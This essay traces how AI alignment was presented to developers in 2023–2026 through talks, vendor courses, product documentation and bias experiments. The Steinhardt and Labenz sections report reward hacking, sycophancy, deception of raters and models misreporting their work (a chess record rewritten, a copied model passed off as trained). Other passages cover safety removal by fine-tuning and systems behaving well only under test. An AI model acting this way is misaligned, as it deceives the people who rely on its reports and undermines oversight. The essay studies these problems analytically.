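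Transcripts exist for the talks by Staples and Liubimov, Karpathy, Schmid and Lambert. The 2024 talks by NVIDIA, IBM and Nguyen are known from abstracts, which speakers write in advance and partly to attract an audience. The Berlin talk shows the risk of relying on abstracts, because its abstract, slides and transcript each contain a different amount about bias. Transcripts can also be wrong. In Karpathy's, an answer that the reward model scores low becomes slightly more likely in future, which is the reverse of how RLHF works, so either he misspoke or the transcriber misheard him.

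Searching for "align" would not produce a reliable count either. The Berlin abstract contains no form of the word, and Karpathy explained RLHF to a large audience of developers without mentioning alignment, so a search would miss both. It would find InstructLab, where the word is part of a method's name. A reliable estimate would have to start with complete conference programs, include the talks that turn out to be irrelevant, and use recordings to check what the speakers said.

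## Talks that told developers about loss of control

At least one audience of developers heard in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. The organizers of a DevFest in Sacramento, California, one of the local conferences that Google Developer Groups hold around the world, invited a speaker on AI safety, who posted the highlights on 14 October. In AI for Safer AI's *Basic Concepts of AI Safety* (2023), the speaker says that "AI safety" often makes people think of ethics, bias, made-up facts, deepfakes and lost jobs. The speaker calls these concerns crucial but wants people to prepare for later dangers too, much as they work to prevent fires.

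The later danger, the speaker said, was that a very intelligent system might not have sensible goals. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might turn everything, including people, into raw material. It could do this without malice, just as people endangered gorillas without meaning to. The speaker also quoted a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published the statement on 30 May, and leaders of the top AI labs had signed it.

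This talk also covered RLHF, but as one of three areas of research into preventing such outcomes. The speaker warned that how well it works depends on the quality of the examples people provide. The other areas were interpretability, which means working out how a model produces its answers by examining its internal parts, and testing models for hidden abilities. The speaker urged people who knew machine learning to get involved, and pointed them to an online course and a free career-advice service.

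Jamie Coombes gave a half-hour talk at EuroPython, a large Python conference, on 21 July 2023, in a track called "Ethics in AI", according to PyVideo's *Language Model Zen* (2023). The abstract imitates the Zen of Python, a well-known list of sayings about good code. Coombes went through the ways to use a language model, from using one unmodified to training one from scratch, and ended with not using one at all, which "may be safer".

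Coombes planned to demonstrate TransformerLens, a software library for examining the inside of a language model. Programmers have plenty of tools that check ordinary code for mistakes, but Coombes considered the equivalent for a model's internals almost nonexistent and proposed more work on open-source ones. So the problem was that developers were building on something they could not inspect. The abstract says that the nature of language models "is fear", but it doesn't explain what there is to fear, and it mentions neither alignment nor loss of control. The abstract is good evidence that developers heard about more than customization and bias, but weaker evidence that they heard about catastrophic risk.

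Amal Iyer's talk was more explicitly about alignment. Iyer worked at Fiddler AI, which sells software that monitors and explains machine learning models. According to the short description in Fiddler AI's *AI Safety and Alignment with Amal Iyer*, aligning large models with human values has become more important because some of their abilities match or exceed those of people. The promising areas of research it lists are scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check), robustness and interpretability. Scalable oversight belongs to the control meaning of alignment, though it's unclear how many practitioners would have recognized the term. The description is undated and doesn't specify an audience or anything for developers to do. The subject also suited the company, since a seller of monitoring tools benefits when people worry about oversight.

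*The Alignment Problem* (Kaklamanos, 2023), a talk dated 20 September 2023, went further. It covered power-seeking and deception, which had also worried Soares and Fallenstein, and the possibility that misaligned systems could gain control of weapons development. The slides carry the address of GWDG, a computing center that serves researchers in Göttingen, Germany. The talk's audience may have included few people who build products, so it adds little to the evidence about developers.

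### A developer's case against extinction risk

Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of the server maker Oxide, argued at length against the claim that AI could cause human extinction. He gave his talk, *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023), at Monktoberfest, a conference run by the developer-focused analyst firm RedMonk. He was responding to people who supported pausing AI. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Cantrill called a pause "brazenly authoritarian" and thought nobody had supported the extinction claim well.

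Cantrill's main argument was that an AI would have to build weapons to kill everyone, and building things takes more than intelligence. He gave examples from Oxide's first machine, whose processor kept restarting after 1.25 seconds. The voltage looked excellent, and the engineers spent weeks on desperate experiments before discovering that a component was setting the voltage correctly but never sending the message that confirmed it. Cantrill credited such discoveries to resilience, teamwork and curiosity, which he thought computer programs lack. He concluded that an AI could help engineers but could not engineer autonomously.

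The story is good evidence that hardware surprises even very capable people, who can't resolve every surprise without experiments. It doesn't show that a program could never run those experiments or keep trying after a failure. For software, the claim about autonomy looks much weaker now. Two years later Labenz (2025), in *Superintelligence Scouting Report*, told a technology audience in Las Vegas that the best models, working in a simple loop of acting and checking the result, had gone from under 20 percent to over 80 percent on a benchmark of programming tasks in 18 months. Cantrill's argument also concerns only extinction. A system could escape its operators' control and do great harm without being able to build a new weapon.

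Cantrill told the audience that the real risks of AI were the ones they already knew, including racism and economic dislocation, and that fear of extinction made these easier to ignore. He wanted existing regulators, such as those responsible for bioweapons research and self-driving cars, to enforce and extend their rules. His audience heard far more about loss of control than Staples's did from her Terminator joke, but he also gave them a reason to work on other problems.

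### Steinhardt's argument from present failures to future ones

The Sacramento speaker presented bias as a current problem and loss of control as a future one, and Cantrill thought that worrying about extinction distracted people from racism. In *Aligning Massive Models*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) argued that some of the failures people already see have the same causes as some of those they fear. He was speaking to 80 machine learning researchers at a workshop organized by people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and two universities, according to *Alignment Workshop Talks*. Unlike most developers, this audience could change how the models worked, not just how they used them.

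Steinhardt used Christiano's term "intent alignment" for getting a system to conform to its designer's goals. These goals are hard to write down because they include honesty and fairness, which are difficult to express as formulas, and unstated conditions such as not breaking the law.

His first example was a traffic simulator in which a program drives one car to improve the flow for everyone. The program's reward is the average speed of all the cars. With a small neural network, the program times its merge onto the highway so that others needn't slow down, and a somewhat larger network does this more smoothly. Once the network passes a certain size, the car stops and blocks the ramp. No other car can enter, so the traffic already on the highway moves very fast. Suppose nine cars travel at 60 miles an hour and the tenth stands still, for an average of 54. If letting the tenth car in would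 slow all ten to 50, blocking the ramp earns the higher reward.

Rewarding shorter average journeys might have prevented this, but the two rewards seemed nearly equivalent until the network was large enough to exploit the difference. Steinhardt used the example to introduce reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designer didn't want, and emergence, in which new behavior appears as a system grows.

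Steinhardt then described similar failures in language models. Above roughly 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), models became more likely to repeat a user's own views back to them, which researchers call sycophancy. They also answered factual questions less accurately when the conversation suggested that the user was less educated. A developer could reasonably report the second problem as bias, since the model treats one group worse than another. Steinhardt also saw it as an early case of a model adapting its answers to what it can infer about the reader, and he expected larger models to be better at this.

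Human feedback corrects some failures. When someone asked the original GPT-3 how to steal from a grocery store, it continued with more questions of the same kind. A later version gave advice, and the next one refused. But Steinhardt pointed out that the people who rate answers often can't tell whether advice is good in the long run, or whether an answer contributes to unfairness in society. Training rewards a model for convincing raters that it has done well, whether it has done well or misled them. As models become more capable, they find more ways to earn the reward, and the raters have to rule out all the bad ones.

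This also limits what people can conclude from success at bias reduction. If raters mark down answers that look prejudiced, a model may learn to avoid such answers, and the raters would see improvement even if the model still treated groups differently in ways that no single answer reveals.

Steinhardt set out the next step more fully in a blog post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. He defined deception as fooling or manipulating a supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns at least as much reward. The definition doesn't require the model to intend to deceive. He expected deception to become easier as conversations grew longer, and as models got better at inferring what people know and became able to act outside the conversation. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had already looked up a user who had posted about hacking it, then called him a threat to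 its security. It could do nothing about him, but Steinhardt imagined a version that could report all his posts to moderators.

Deception might also appear suddenly. In the post's example, raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that nobody catches gets 6.5, and one that somebody catches gets 1. If p is the probability of escaping notice, deception pays on average when

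6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6

which means that p must exceed about 0.91. A model that would escape notice 90 percent of the time can expect 5.95 points from deception and does better to be honest. At 92 percent it can expect 6.06 and does better to deceive. The change would be more gradual in practice, because some questions make deception easier than others. Still, tests might find almost no serious deception in a model until it was already good at it.

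Steinhardt also worried about another ability, optimization, by which he meant searching a wide range of possible actions for ways to reach a goal. People write with plans in mind and often write about other people's plans, so a model that predicts text well has to represent planning to some extent. Reinforcement learning could then train the model to use that ability to earn reward. He imagined a personal assistant whose task is to maximize its user's long-term success and well-being. It might slowly persuade the user to accept easier standards of success, which would raise its score without helping the user by their original standards.

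The early steps of this argument rest on observed behavior, and the later ones on trends that might have stopped. Steinhardt acknowledged that the abilities he described might not emerge, but he thought it more than 50 percent likely that both would lead to reward hacking in future models. Labenz's examples from 2025 support much of this. One model that was losing at chess rewrote the game record to give itself a better position. Another, asked to speed up a training process, copied the finished model, added random noise and presented the result as its own work. ChatGPT had become so sycophantic that it praised absurd business ideas, which Labenz attributed partly to training on users' approval.

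Operators who notice reward hacking can still retrain the system, so it is not yet loss of control. They would lose control only if the system had both the ability to resist correction and the reason to resist that Soares and Fallenstein described. Steinhardt's case is strongest against the idea that sycophancy and unequal treatment are ordinary product faults with no bearing on more capable systems. He recommended looking for deception and planning in existing models, and making models honest on questions whose answers raters can't verify.

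### Developer conferences after the warnings of 2023

Steinhardt spoke before the public warnings of 2023. The pause letter came out about four weeks before Staples and Liubimov's talk in Berlin, and the extinction statement came out a week after Karpathy's talk at Microsoft Build. On 1 and 2 November, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm and problems of control. By then the debate had reached some developers, as the talks in Sacramento and at Monktoberfest show, but it is less clear that the debate changed conference programs.

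AI Engineer, a conference series for people who build products with AI models, held its first summit in San Francisco in October 2023. It advertised talks on agents, user experience, infrastructure and code generation. It also announced that a new discipline was going "#foom". People who worry about AI use that word for a machine's explosive self-improvement, but here it referred to the profession. Notes in Chinese on ihower.tw describe an event for application engineers that covered frameworks and prompts more than model training. Such an audience had little immediate use for RLHF, whether to customize a model or to control one.

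The series' larger event, the World's Fair, had nine tracks in June 2024, none named for safety or alignment (AI Engineer, 2024). One workshop taught "controllable agents", but the problem it addressed was that unreliability was limiting the use of agents in products. By 2025 there were 18 tracks, and AI Engineer (2025) used "align" alongside "finetune" to describe one on reasoning models. The security track covered what an agent should have permission to access. The 2026 plan had 29 tracks, again without a separate one for safety or alignment, and put RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles, under post-training (AI Engineer, 2026).

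However, a talk can be relevant even when its track name doesn't suggest it. At the 2025 event, Mark Bissell of Goodfire, an interpretability company, explained how to look inside a model and change what it does in *Why you should care about AI interpretability* (Bissell, 2025). According to the organizer's write-up, he told a model to keep his email address confidential, and it agreed but then revealed the address when he asked. After he strengthened an internal feature associated with sensitive information by about 60 percent, the model refused. In another demonstration, the software detected when a model was about to discuss drinks and inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola. He also suggested comparing a model's internal features before and after training to see whether it had become more sycophantic. Researchers hope to use interpretability to detect deception, but Bissell mostly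 presented it to engineers as a way to fix and customize products.

The AI Conference, also in San Francisco, covered alignment as early as September 2023. Its list of topics included designing systems "aligned with human values and goals" alongside fairness, accountability and privacy (The AI Conference, 2023). In 2024 it held a panel on SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic harm from very large models. The panel might be a sign of growing interest, but a bill that could affect the industry would have been an obvious subject anyway.

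The record doesn't show that developer programs changed because of the events of 2023, since AI Engineer has no earlier program for comparison and a new track or panel could have many causes. Researchers' own meetings did grow. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, brought together more than 200 people for the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), compared with 80 at the workshop where Steinhardt spoke, although the later event also included policymakers.

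Labenz's Las Vegas talk is the clearest later example of a speaker connecting these concerns to developers' work. He warned that 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning could remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. He also described an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to praise Hitler and suggest enslaving humanity, which nobody had trained them to do. Labenz still considered fine-tuning powerful and useful for businesses, but advised his audience to deploy fine-tuned models only in a very controlled way.

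## Vendor tutorials, courses and product documentation

Developers who wanted to try alignment themselves could use tutorials and courses from the companies that made the tools. These materials are primary evidence of what the companies taught, but not independent evidence that the methods work. They are also harder to date than talks, because a company can rewrite a web page and leave its address, and sometimes its date, unchanged.

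Hugging Face published the explainer *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out. Lead author Nathan Lambert, who later gave the Stanford talk on open models, and three co-authors wrote that RLHF had made it possible to begin aligning a model trained on general text with "complex human values". Their examples were creativity in a story, truth in an informative text and code that runs, which are more ordinary than the phrase suggests. They did not discuss bias between social groups or loss of control.

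They acknowledged that even the improved models could still produce harmful or false text without showing any uncertainty, and that annotators often disagreed about which answer was better. They also saw no point at which anyone could call a model complete, because RLHF deals with human judgment.

Hugging Face stood to gain from interest in RLHF because it offered TRL, a free library for running it on models in the Hugging Face ecosystem, and hosted Anthropic's large data set of human preferences. But the explainer also covers two other libraries, so the promotion is fairly mild. The page's reading list includes Meta's Llama 2, a model from 2023, so someone edited the page after it was published. The phrase about human values is probably original, but the current page alone isn't enough to confirm that.

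### Alignment as a stage of the project

In mid-2023 AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, and the online school DeepLearning.AI launched *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, a course for people who build products with language models. In AWS's announcement of the same name, the developer advocate Antje Barth promised that the three-week course would prepare data scientists and engineers for "real-world applications." They would learn to define a problem, choose a model, adapt it, prepare it for deployment and build it into a business application.

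Alignment came in the middle of this sequence, in a stage called "Adapt and align model". *An Approach to the Generative AI Project Lifecyle* (2023), written by someone who had just finished the course, said that the sequence could apply to any project and that the most important step was to define the scope as narrowly as possible. That is sensible advice for a product, but it also makes alignment a task that one team can finish before launch, for one narrow use.

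Huang (2023), in *Generative AI with LLMs Week 3 (1)*, recorded the course's early wording on 29 June. Under "Aligning models with human values", Huang listed toxic language, aggressive responses and dangerous information as the bad behavior to correct, followed by "helpful, honest, harmless". Another learner's fuller notes, *Week 3 Part 1*, contain the same list. Neither includes bias between social groups. The fuller notes also mention another use of RLHF, personalization, in which a model learns each user's preferences and acts as a personal assistant or draws up an individual learning plan.

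The instructors explained RLHF with the same dog example as the Berlin talk. They said training repeats until the model meets some criterion, such as a helpfulness threshold that the developer has defined, or reaches a maximum number of steps, for example 20,000. According to *Week 3 Part 1*, the result is a "human-aligned LLM" that the developer can use in an application. The course thus let developers decide when a model counted as aligned, although Lambert and his co-authors had denied that there was any such end point.

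Some ideas from research on loss of control reached these learners in a milder form. Reward hacking, which Steinhardt had illustrated with a car that blocks a highway ramp, appears in the course as a problem of style. A model being trained for low toxicity begins to describe products as "most awesome" and "most incredible" because such language scores well. The remedy is the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. The example is accurate, and learners could see from it why a high score might mislead them, but the worst outcome it suggests is exaggerated product descriptions.

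A quiz question also used "interpretability" differently from how researchers usually do. Its correct answer was that RLHF can improve interpretability, because feedback can train a model to explain its decisions. People who rate explanations can reward one that sounds convincing, but they can't normally check whether it matches what happened inside the model.

The course reached far more people than any of the talks. A third-party copy of Coursera's page for *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, from September 2024, gives 298,438 enrollments. The copy is a weak source, but later figures make its count plausible. Coursera's own page showed 410,300 enrollments in October 2025, and the count had reached 436,084 by May 2026. Enrolling is easy and the lessons on alignment come in the last week, so many of those enrolled may not have reached them. Still, if only one in ten of those enrolled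 by September 2024 did, nearly 30,000 people had heard this account of alignment.

In the version of *Generative AI with Large Language Models* (2025) that DeepLearning.AI released on its own platform in October 2025, the video on the purpose of alignment, "Aligning models with human values", lasts 3 minutes and 10 seconds. The videos on how to align models, including an optional one on PPO, last about 46 minutes in total.

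AWS had a clear interest in teaching the subject this way, because it rents out computers, and developers who conclude that every product needs its own round of adapting and aligning will need to rent them. According to DeepLearning.AI's page for *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, all four instructors worked for AWS, two as developer advocates and two as solutions architects, who help customers design systems. The exercises ran in an AWS environment.

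### What learners measured in the lab

The course's last exercise was meant to show learners how RLHF aligns a model with human values. They would train a model to be less harmful and compare its scores before and after training. *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernando, 2023) includes the code and full output from a run that July.

The model was FLAN-T5, which Ozdemir also used, and it had already been trained to summarize everyday conversations. The reward was the raw "not hate" score from a Meta hate speech classifier. AWS presented the exercise as RLHF, but learners did not compare answers or collect human feedback.

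Fernando first tried the classifier on two sentences. One reported that somebody had told Tommy he didn't like a movie. The classifier gave it a 0.4 percent probability of hate and a reward of 3.11. The other described the movie as "terrible, dumb and stupid", and it got a 74 percent probability of hate and a reward of −0.69. The second sentence insults a film, not a person or a social group, and it might be an accurate report of what somebody said. AWS had suggested summarizing conversations with customers as a practical use, but a summary that faithfully reported an angry customer's complaint could receive a low reward.

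Training consisted of ten rounds of 16 conversations, or about 2 percent of the roughly 8,000 available. Fernando then calculated

toxicity score = average of P(hate) over 11 test conversations

where P(hate) is the probability from the same classifier that had supplied the reward. The classifier read each conversation together with its summary, so much of the text behind the score was not the model's work. The average was 0.030 before training and 0.043 afterwards. The code reported this as an improvement of −46 percent.

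The percentage makes the change look much larger than it was. The score rose by 1.4 percentage points from a very low starting level, and the model chose its words partly at random, so even an unchanged model would score differently on a second attempt. If one treats the two sets of scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.022, which is more than the difference itself. (Both sets used the same conversations, so a proper test would compare them pair by pair, but 11 pairs are still very few.)

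Other learners were puzzled by their scores too. In the DeepLearning.AI forum thread *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, Chris asked what had gone wrong, and someone else reported the same problem. The learner who started *Feedback on Lab 3* got a better score but poor summaries, and the one who started *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?* wasn't sure the model had learned anything useful.

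| Run | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fernando | 0.030 | 0.043 | 46% worse |
| Chris | 0.027 | 0.044 | 64% worse |
| Reply to Chris | 0.018 | 0.029 | 56% worse |
| *Feedback on Lab 3* | Not given | Not given | 20% better |
| *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?* | Not given | Not given | 10% better |

Someone replying to Chris on the forum said that other learners had seen the expected improvement, some after rerunning the lab, and suggested that chance might be involved. People with odd results are also more likely to post them. These runs therefore don't show that RLHF makes models more toxic, but they do show that the lab's test was too small for learners to tell whether their training had worked.

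A larger test would have made the toxicity score more reliable, but the score would still have left out most of what the course called alignment. One of Fernando's conversations is about a burglary. The original model's summary mentions the break-in. In the trained model's summary, the residents "decide to open the window" and find their television and stereo among the items "borrowed". The reward rose from 2.14 to 2.34. One pair of summaries can't establish that training taught the model to avoid unpleasant facts, but a learner who looked only at the reward would have counted this change as progress.

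Bias could also have gone unnoticed. In another conversation a child asks their mother to check a school paper, and both models call the child "her", although the conversation never gives the child's sex. A single guess means little, but if a model regularly guessed people's sex from their jobs, its polite summaries would still get excellent toxicity scores. A learner could check for this by swapping the jobs or names in otherwise identical conversations and comparing the summaries, but the lab did not include this step.

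The score also did not cover dangerous information, which was on the course's own list of bad behavior, because instructions for something dangerous can be polite. It did not measure whether people could correct or stop a more capable system. Learners had little chance to question the choice of measure because the code came ready to run. One learner, reviewing the course on Coursera in July 2023, complained of "executing someone else's pre-baked code".

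A shorter DeepLearning.AI course on Google Cloud's tools, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, included a warning that RLHF doesn't solve every problem of truthfulness and toxicity. The course used Llama 2, so it dates from July 2023 or later. Its instructors recommended RLHF for tasks that have no single correct answer and where the developer finds it hard to describe the desired output. This is a more modest and defensible reason to use RLHF than aligning a model with human values.

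A few sellers did promise less bias. Label Studio's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the resource page for the Berlin talk, presented RLHF as a way to adjust for "internet-scaled biases". The description of O'Reilly's *Aligning Large Language Models*, a paid online course in November 2024, said that alignment prevents "potential biases and misuses". That is a strong claim, and the AWS lab suggests how a developer might come to believe it, by training a model against a toxicity classifier and taking a lower toxicity score as evidence of less prejudice.

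### Control as a product feature

NVIDIA was even more explicit in treating alignment as customization. In 2023 it released SteerLM, a method that lets developers adjust a model's answers after training. NVIDIA complained that RLHF required complicated training and suffered from "a lack of user control". Control here means being able to choose what the output is like, such as making a chatbot funnier or more formal. A developer can have this kind of control whether or not anybody could stop a far more capable system from acting against people.

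SteerLM's training has four steps. First, a model learns from human-rated conversations to predict scores for qualities such as helpfulness, humor and creativity. The developer then uses this model to score other conversations. Next, a language model trains on these conversations with their scores attached, and so learns which kinds of answers go with high humor or low toxicity. Finally, the language model generates new answers with quality set to the maximum and trains on those too.

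NVIDIA's tutorial ends with a question about where and when techno music originated. The code adds twelve settings to the question. Quality and helpfulness are set to 4, and the other ten, including humor, toxicity, hate speech, political content and moral judgment, are set to 0. The person asking doesn't have to choose these numbers or even see them. NVIDIA often refers to "user" control, but in this example the user is the developer, who decides how the model will respond to everyone else.

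NVIDIA also claimed that companies could "curb undesired model biases by controlling sensitive attributes". None of the twelve settings in the tutorial measures whether a model treats social groups differently. The closest are toxicity and hate speech.

NVIDIA suggested a contrasting use in *Take the Wheel*, an announcement for businesses. It imagined a chatbot that a firm could tailor in real time to customers' "changing attitudes, demographics or circumstances". Some tailoring is harmless or useful, such as plainer language for a child. But changing a model's answers according to demographics means treating social groups differently on purpose. Companies and critics could reasonably disagree about whether that is customization or bias, and NVIDIA did not explain how a developer should tell them apart.

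As evidence that SteerLM worked, NVIDIA reported that its 43-billion-parameter model scored 655.75 on an automatic test of answer quality. That was about 1.5 percent higher than the 646.25 scored by Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter model. A 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained with RLHF scored 612.75. Because the models differ in size, these scores don't isolate the effect of SteerLM. They also don't measure bias or how accurately the settings work.

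NVIDIA offered the method as a free download but had a commercial interest in it. The company planned to build it into NeMo, its software for creating and running large models, and to offer businesses security and support. It promised that one model could serve "dozens or even hundreds of use cases". Each new use would give customers another reason to run the model, which would benefit NVIDIA if they used its chips.

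### A chatbot that knows the company rules

By March 2024, researchers at IBM were arguing that companies should not leave alignment to the firms that supply their models. In *Alignment Studio*, Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) accepted that suppliers could deal with common problems such as hate and profanity. But what counts as a problem can vary between companies. A medical application shouldn't treat the names of body parts as profanity, and a complaints system has to keep working when customers swear. A bank might not want its chatbot to mention competitors. They explicitly called alignment to such particular rules "a form of personalization or customization".

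Their main example was a chatbot for IBM employees that would answer all kinds of questions while following the company's business conduct guidelines. The guidelines are 46 pages long and contain 306 enforceable policies. Training on the raw document would teach the model the vocabulary of the policies but not how to apply them. So the researchers turned parts of it into sample questions and answers and had other language models write more in the same style. They produced 100,000 examples and kept about 76,000 for training. They also wrote short scenarios, such as an employee named Asha politely declining to tell a friend about a confidential deal, and paired them with scenarios in which somebody breaks the rule.

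Some rules depend on facts that the document leaves out. For example, a model can't apply the rule against working for a competitor without knowing which companies compete with IBM. The researchers therefore added structured information about organizations and the relations between them. Where rules conflict, their design allows a separate reward model for each rule and lets the company decide how to weight them.

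The finished model seemed better at applying the rules. In one test question, an imaginary employee asked what inside information about IBM's new venture fund they could send to their brother, who ran an AI startup. The model without the extra training defined inside information. The trained model answered "None" and explained why. This improvement is more useful to an employee than a small change in a toxicity score. But the researchers showed only a few examples and gave no overall success rate.

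IBM called the first model in its experiment "unaligned", meaning only that it had not been trained on IBM's rules. The model could already follow instructions, so it was at least partly aligned by the standard of OpenAI's January 2022 announcement.

Achintalwar and colleagues also wrote about control, and compared their system to a thermostat. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off to bring it closer to the chosen setting. Similarly, a company chooses its rules, tests the chatbot's answers and retrains it where it falls short. The comparison works well as long as the tests measure what matters. Unlike a furnace, the systems that Soares and Fallenstein worried about might recognize a test and behave well only until it ended. The company would then see good test results from a system that was out of control.

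IBM's researchers still took testing seriously. They asked people to look for prompts that made the chatbot break the rules, compared its answers with those of the untrained model, and held that evaluation should continue for as long as anyone uses the system. Work on alignment in the sense of control needs these practices too, but IBM's researchers were testing whether the chatbot enforced the company's wishes, and the company would also be using it to guide employees.

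The researchers stressed that developers can do this kind of alignment only if they have access to open models, and they described it as a way to take power away from model suppliers. They listed a Chinese legal requirement that AI content reflect "core socialist values" among the possible goals, while noting that they might not agree with every example. There is a principled case for letting communities set their own rules. The approach also suited IBM, which had its own Granite models and many corporate customers with their own rules, who would each need help if alignment differed for every company.

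### How the wording changed after 2024

*What is large language model (LLM) alignment?* (2025), from the data-labeling software company Snorkel AI, compares alignment to on-the-job training. A new employee can do the work but doesn't yet know how the company likes it done, so a manager observes and gives feedback. The article is dated 22 January but cites research from 2026, so it has changed since then, and its current text is not evidence of what developers read between 2022 and 2024.

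The comparison is easy to understand, and it presents alignment as a management task. It also assumes that the employee wants to do the job. When an employee behaves well only while watched, managers usually try other methods before training.

Snorkel AI points out that OpenAI hired more than 1,000 contractors in six months of 2023 to create and label alignment data, which few organizations could afford. Its product lets experts explain why an answer is bad and turns the explanation into an automatic rule. For example, a rule can give a low rating to an answer that lacks the bulleted list the user asked for. Another suggested rule uses a sentiment classifier to mark down answers with a negative tone. That could penalize an answer that correctly tells a customer the bank has refused a loan, much as the AWS lab could penalize an accurate summary of an angry complaint.

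Snorkel AI calls alignment "the forever stage" because companies keep changing their products, policies and brand guidelines. This is true of many products, but Snorkel AI also has a commercial interest in saying so, since customers would need its software each time they made such a change.

The rewritten page now covers systems that take actions as well as those that produce text. In one example, a customer-service agent must get a supervisor's approval for an unusual refund, and the surrounding software enforces the rule even if the model ignores it. This is closer to the control meaning of alignment than anything in the AWS course, though the stakes are low. Snorkel AI also warns that a higher reward score doesn't prove that a model is broadly aligned, and recommends testing on new cases, which would have helped learners in the 2023 AWS lab.

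By June 2026, IBM's explainer *What is LLM alignment?* had moved further toward the older concern. It begins with human values and predictable behavior, but adds that in the long term alignment is essential to avoiding or minimizing "existential dangers" from hypothetical systems at least as capable as people. It includes the paperclip story that the Sacramento speaker told, and says nobody can know for certain whether alignment can prevent an AI apocalypse. This wording is from 2026, and an earlier version might have been quite different.

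IBM also uses two terms from research on loss of control, but with different meanings. It uses "outer alignment" to mean fine-tuning a model after its initial training, and "inner alignment" to mean building values into the initial training. Researchers more often use "outer alignment" for whether people have chosen the right goal to train toward, and "inner alignment" for whether the system has actually acquired that goal. At any stage of training, a system could learn some other goal that happens to earn the same reward. IBM's definitions replace the question of what a system is trying to do with a choice about when to intervene.

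IBM describes outer alignment as a thin layer over the original model, and cites research in which further training on harmless school math problems significantly weakened that alignment. A company that fine-tunes a safe model for its own product might therefore make the model less safe, even if its training data contains nothing harmful.

For inner alignment, IBM relies on a 2025 study of safer initial training. The researchers measured how often attackers got a model to produce harmful answers after it had trained on the same kind of mathematics problems. Attacks succeeded 38.8 percent of the time with ordinary data. The rate rose to 43.8 percent when the researchers kept only the safest texts, apparently because the model had never learned to respond to unsafe material. Rewriting risky texts to add context lowered the rate to 33.6 percent. Examples of refusals and moral reasoning lowered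 it to 20 percent, and a special way of choosing answers lowered it to 8.3 percent.

These results raise doubts about a sales claim on the same page. IBM presents its Granite models as proof that inner alignment is possible, because it trains them entirely on "enterprise-safe data". But in the study, keeping only the safest data made the model easier to attack. IBM may prepare its data in other ways too, but the phrase alone doesn't show that the models are safer. The page, which now discusses existential danger, ends with links to IBM's governance software and consulting.

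In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to put faithfulness to human intent first. OpenAI had also focused on intent in its January 2022 announcement, where it said that GPT-3 was not aligned with its users. Under the new version, though, the models' service to people is subject to human oversight and to firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and developers can customize a model only within those boundaries.

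## Experiments on whether preference training reduces bias

The Berlin slide described RLHF as a way to fit a model to somebody's needs "while reducing bias", and O'Reilly's course description said alignment prevents potential biases. Neither included a measurement of bias, but researchers have measured it in experiments on preference training, which here means any training on judgments about which answer is better, including RLHF and DPO. The results depend heavily on whether the test explicitly mentions a social group.

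### What OpenAI measured in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested toxicity and bias separately. For toxicity, they had GPT-3 and InstructGPT complete 5,000 unfinished sentences from the RealToxicityPrompts data set, and an automatic classifier scored how toxic each continuation was. They deliberately included many toxic sentences, so the scores are higher than they would be in ordinary use. The models worked under three conditions: with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible.

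For bias, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. Winogender has 120 pairs, such as one in which a mechanic reports that "he" or "she" has completed a repair. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508, including one about a hard worker named either Carl or Jerome. The researchers calculated how probable each sentence was for the model, relative to the other, and turned the two probabilities into a single number, the entropy:

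H = −p₁ · log₂ p₁ − p₂ · log₂ p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the relative probabilities, which add up to 1. If the model has no preference, both are 0.5 and H is 1. An 80–20 split gives an H of 0.72, and a 95–5 split gives 0.29. The researchers took higher entropy to mean less bias. The table gives the results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

| Test | Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
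| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity | Respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity | Offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |
| Winogender entropy (higher is better) | None | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Winogender entropy | Respectful | 0.796 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy (higher is better) | None | 0.410 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy | Respectful | 0.362 | 0.243 |

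InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respect. With those prompts, its average toxicity score was about 16 percent lower, and the paper's summary reports about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs. Human raters who judged answers to 1,729 of the prompts found the same pattern. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT's score was 40 percent higher than GPT-3's. Much of the toxicity result therefore reflects better instruction following, which also helps users who want toxic output.

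Scores on the bias benchmarks did not improve meaningfully. Without an instruction, entropy rose by 0.002 on one test and 0.003 on the other, and at the two smaller model sizes it changed by at most 0.01. With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT had lower entropy than GPT-3 on both tests, which counts as more bias, even though the instruction contained the word "unbiased".

Entropy is a rather crude measure, though, because it records how strongly a model favors one sentence but not whether that sentence is the stereotype. A model that made every mechanic a woman would score as badly as one that made every mechanic a man. Ouyang and colleagues thought the instructed models might simply be more certain of their answers. Their results don't establish that RLHF made the model more prejudiced, but they also don't support the claim that it reduced prejudice.

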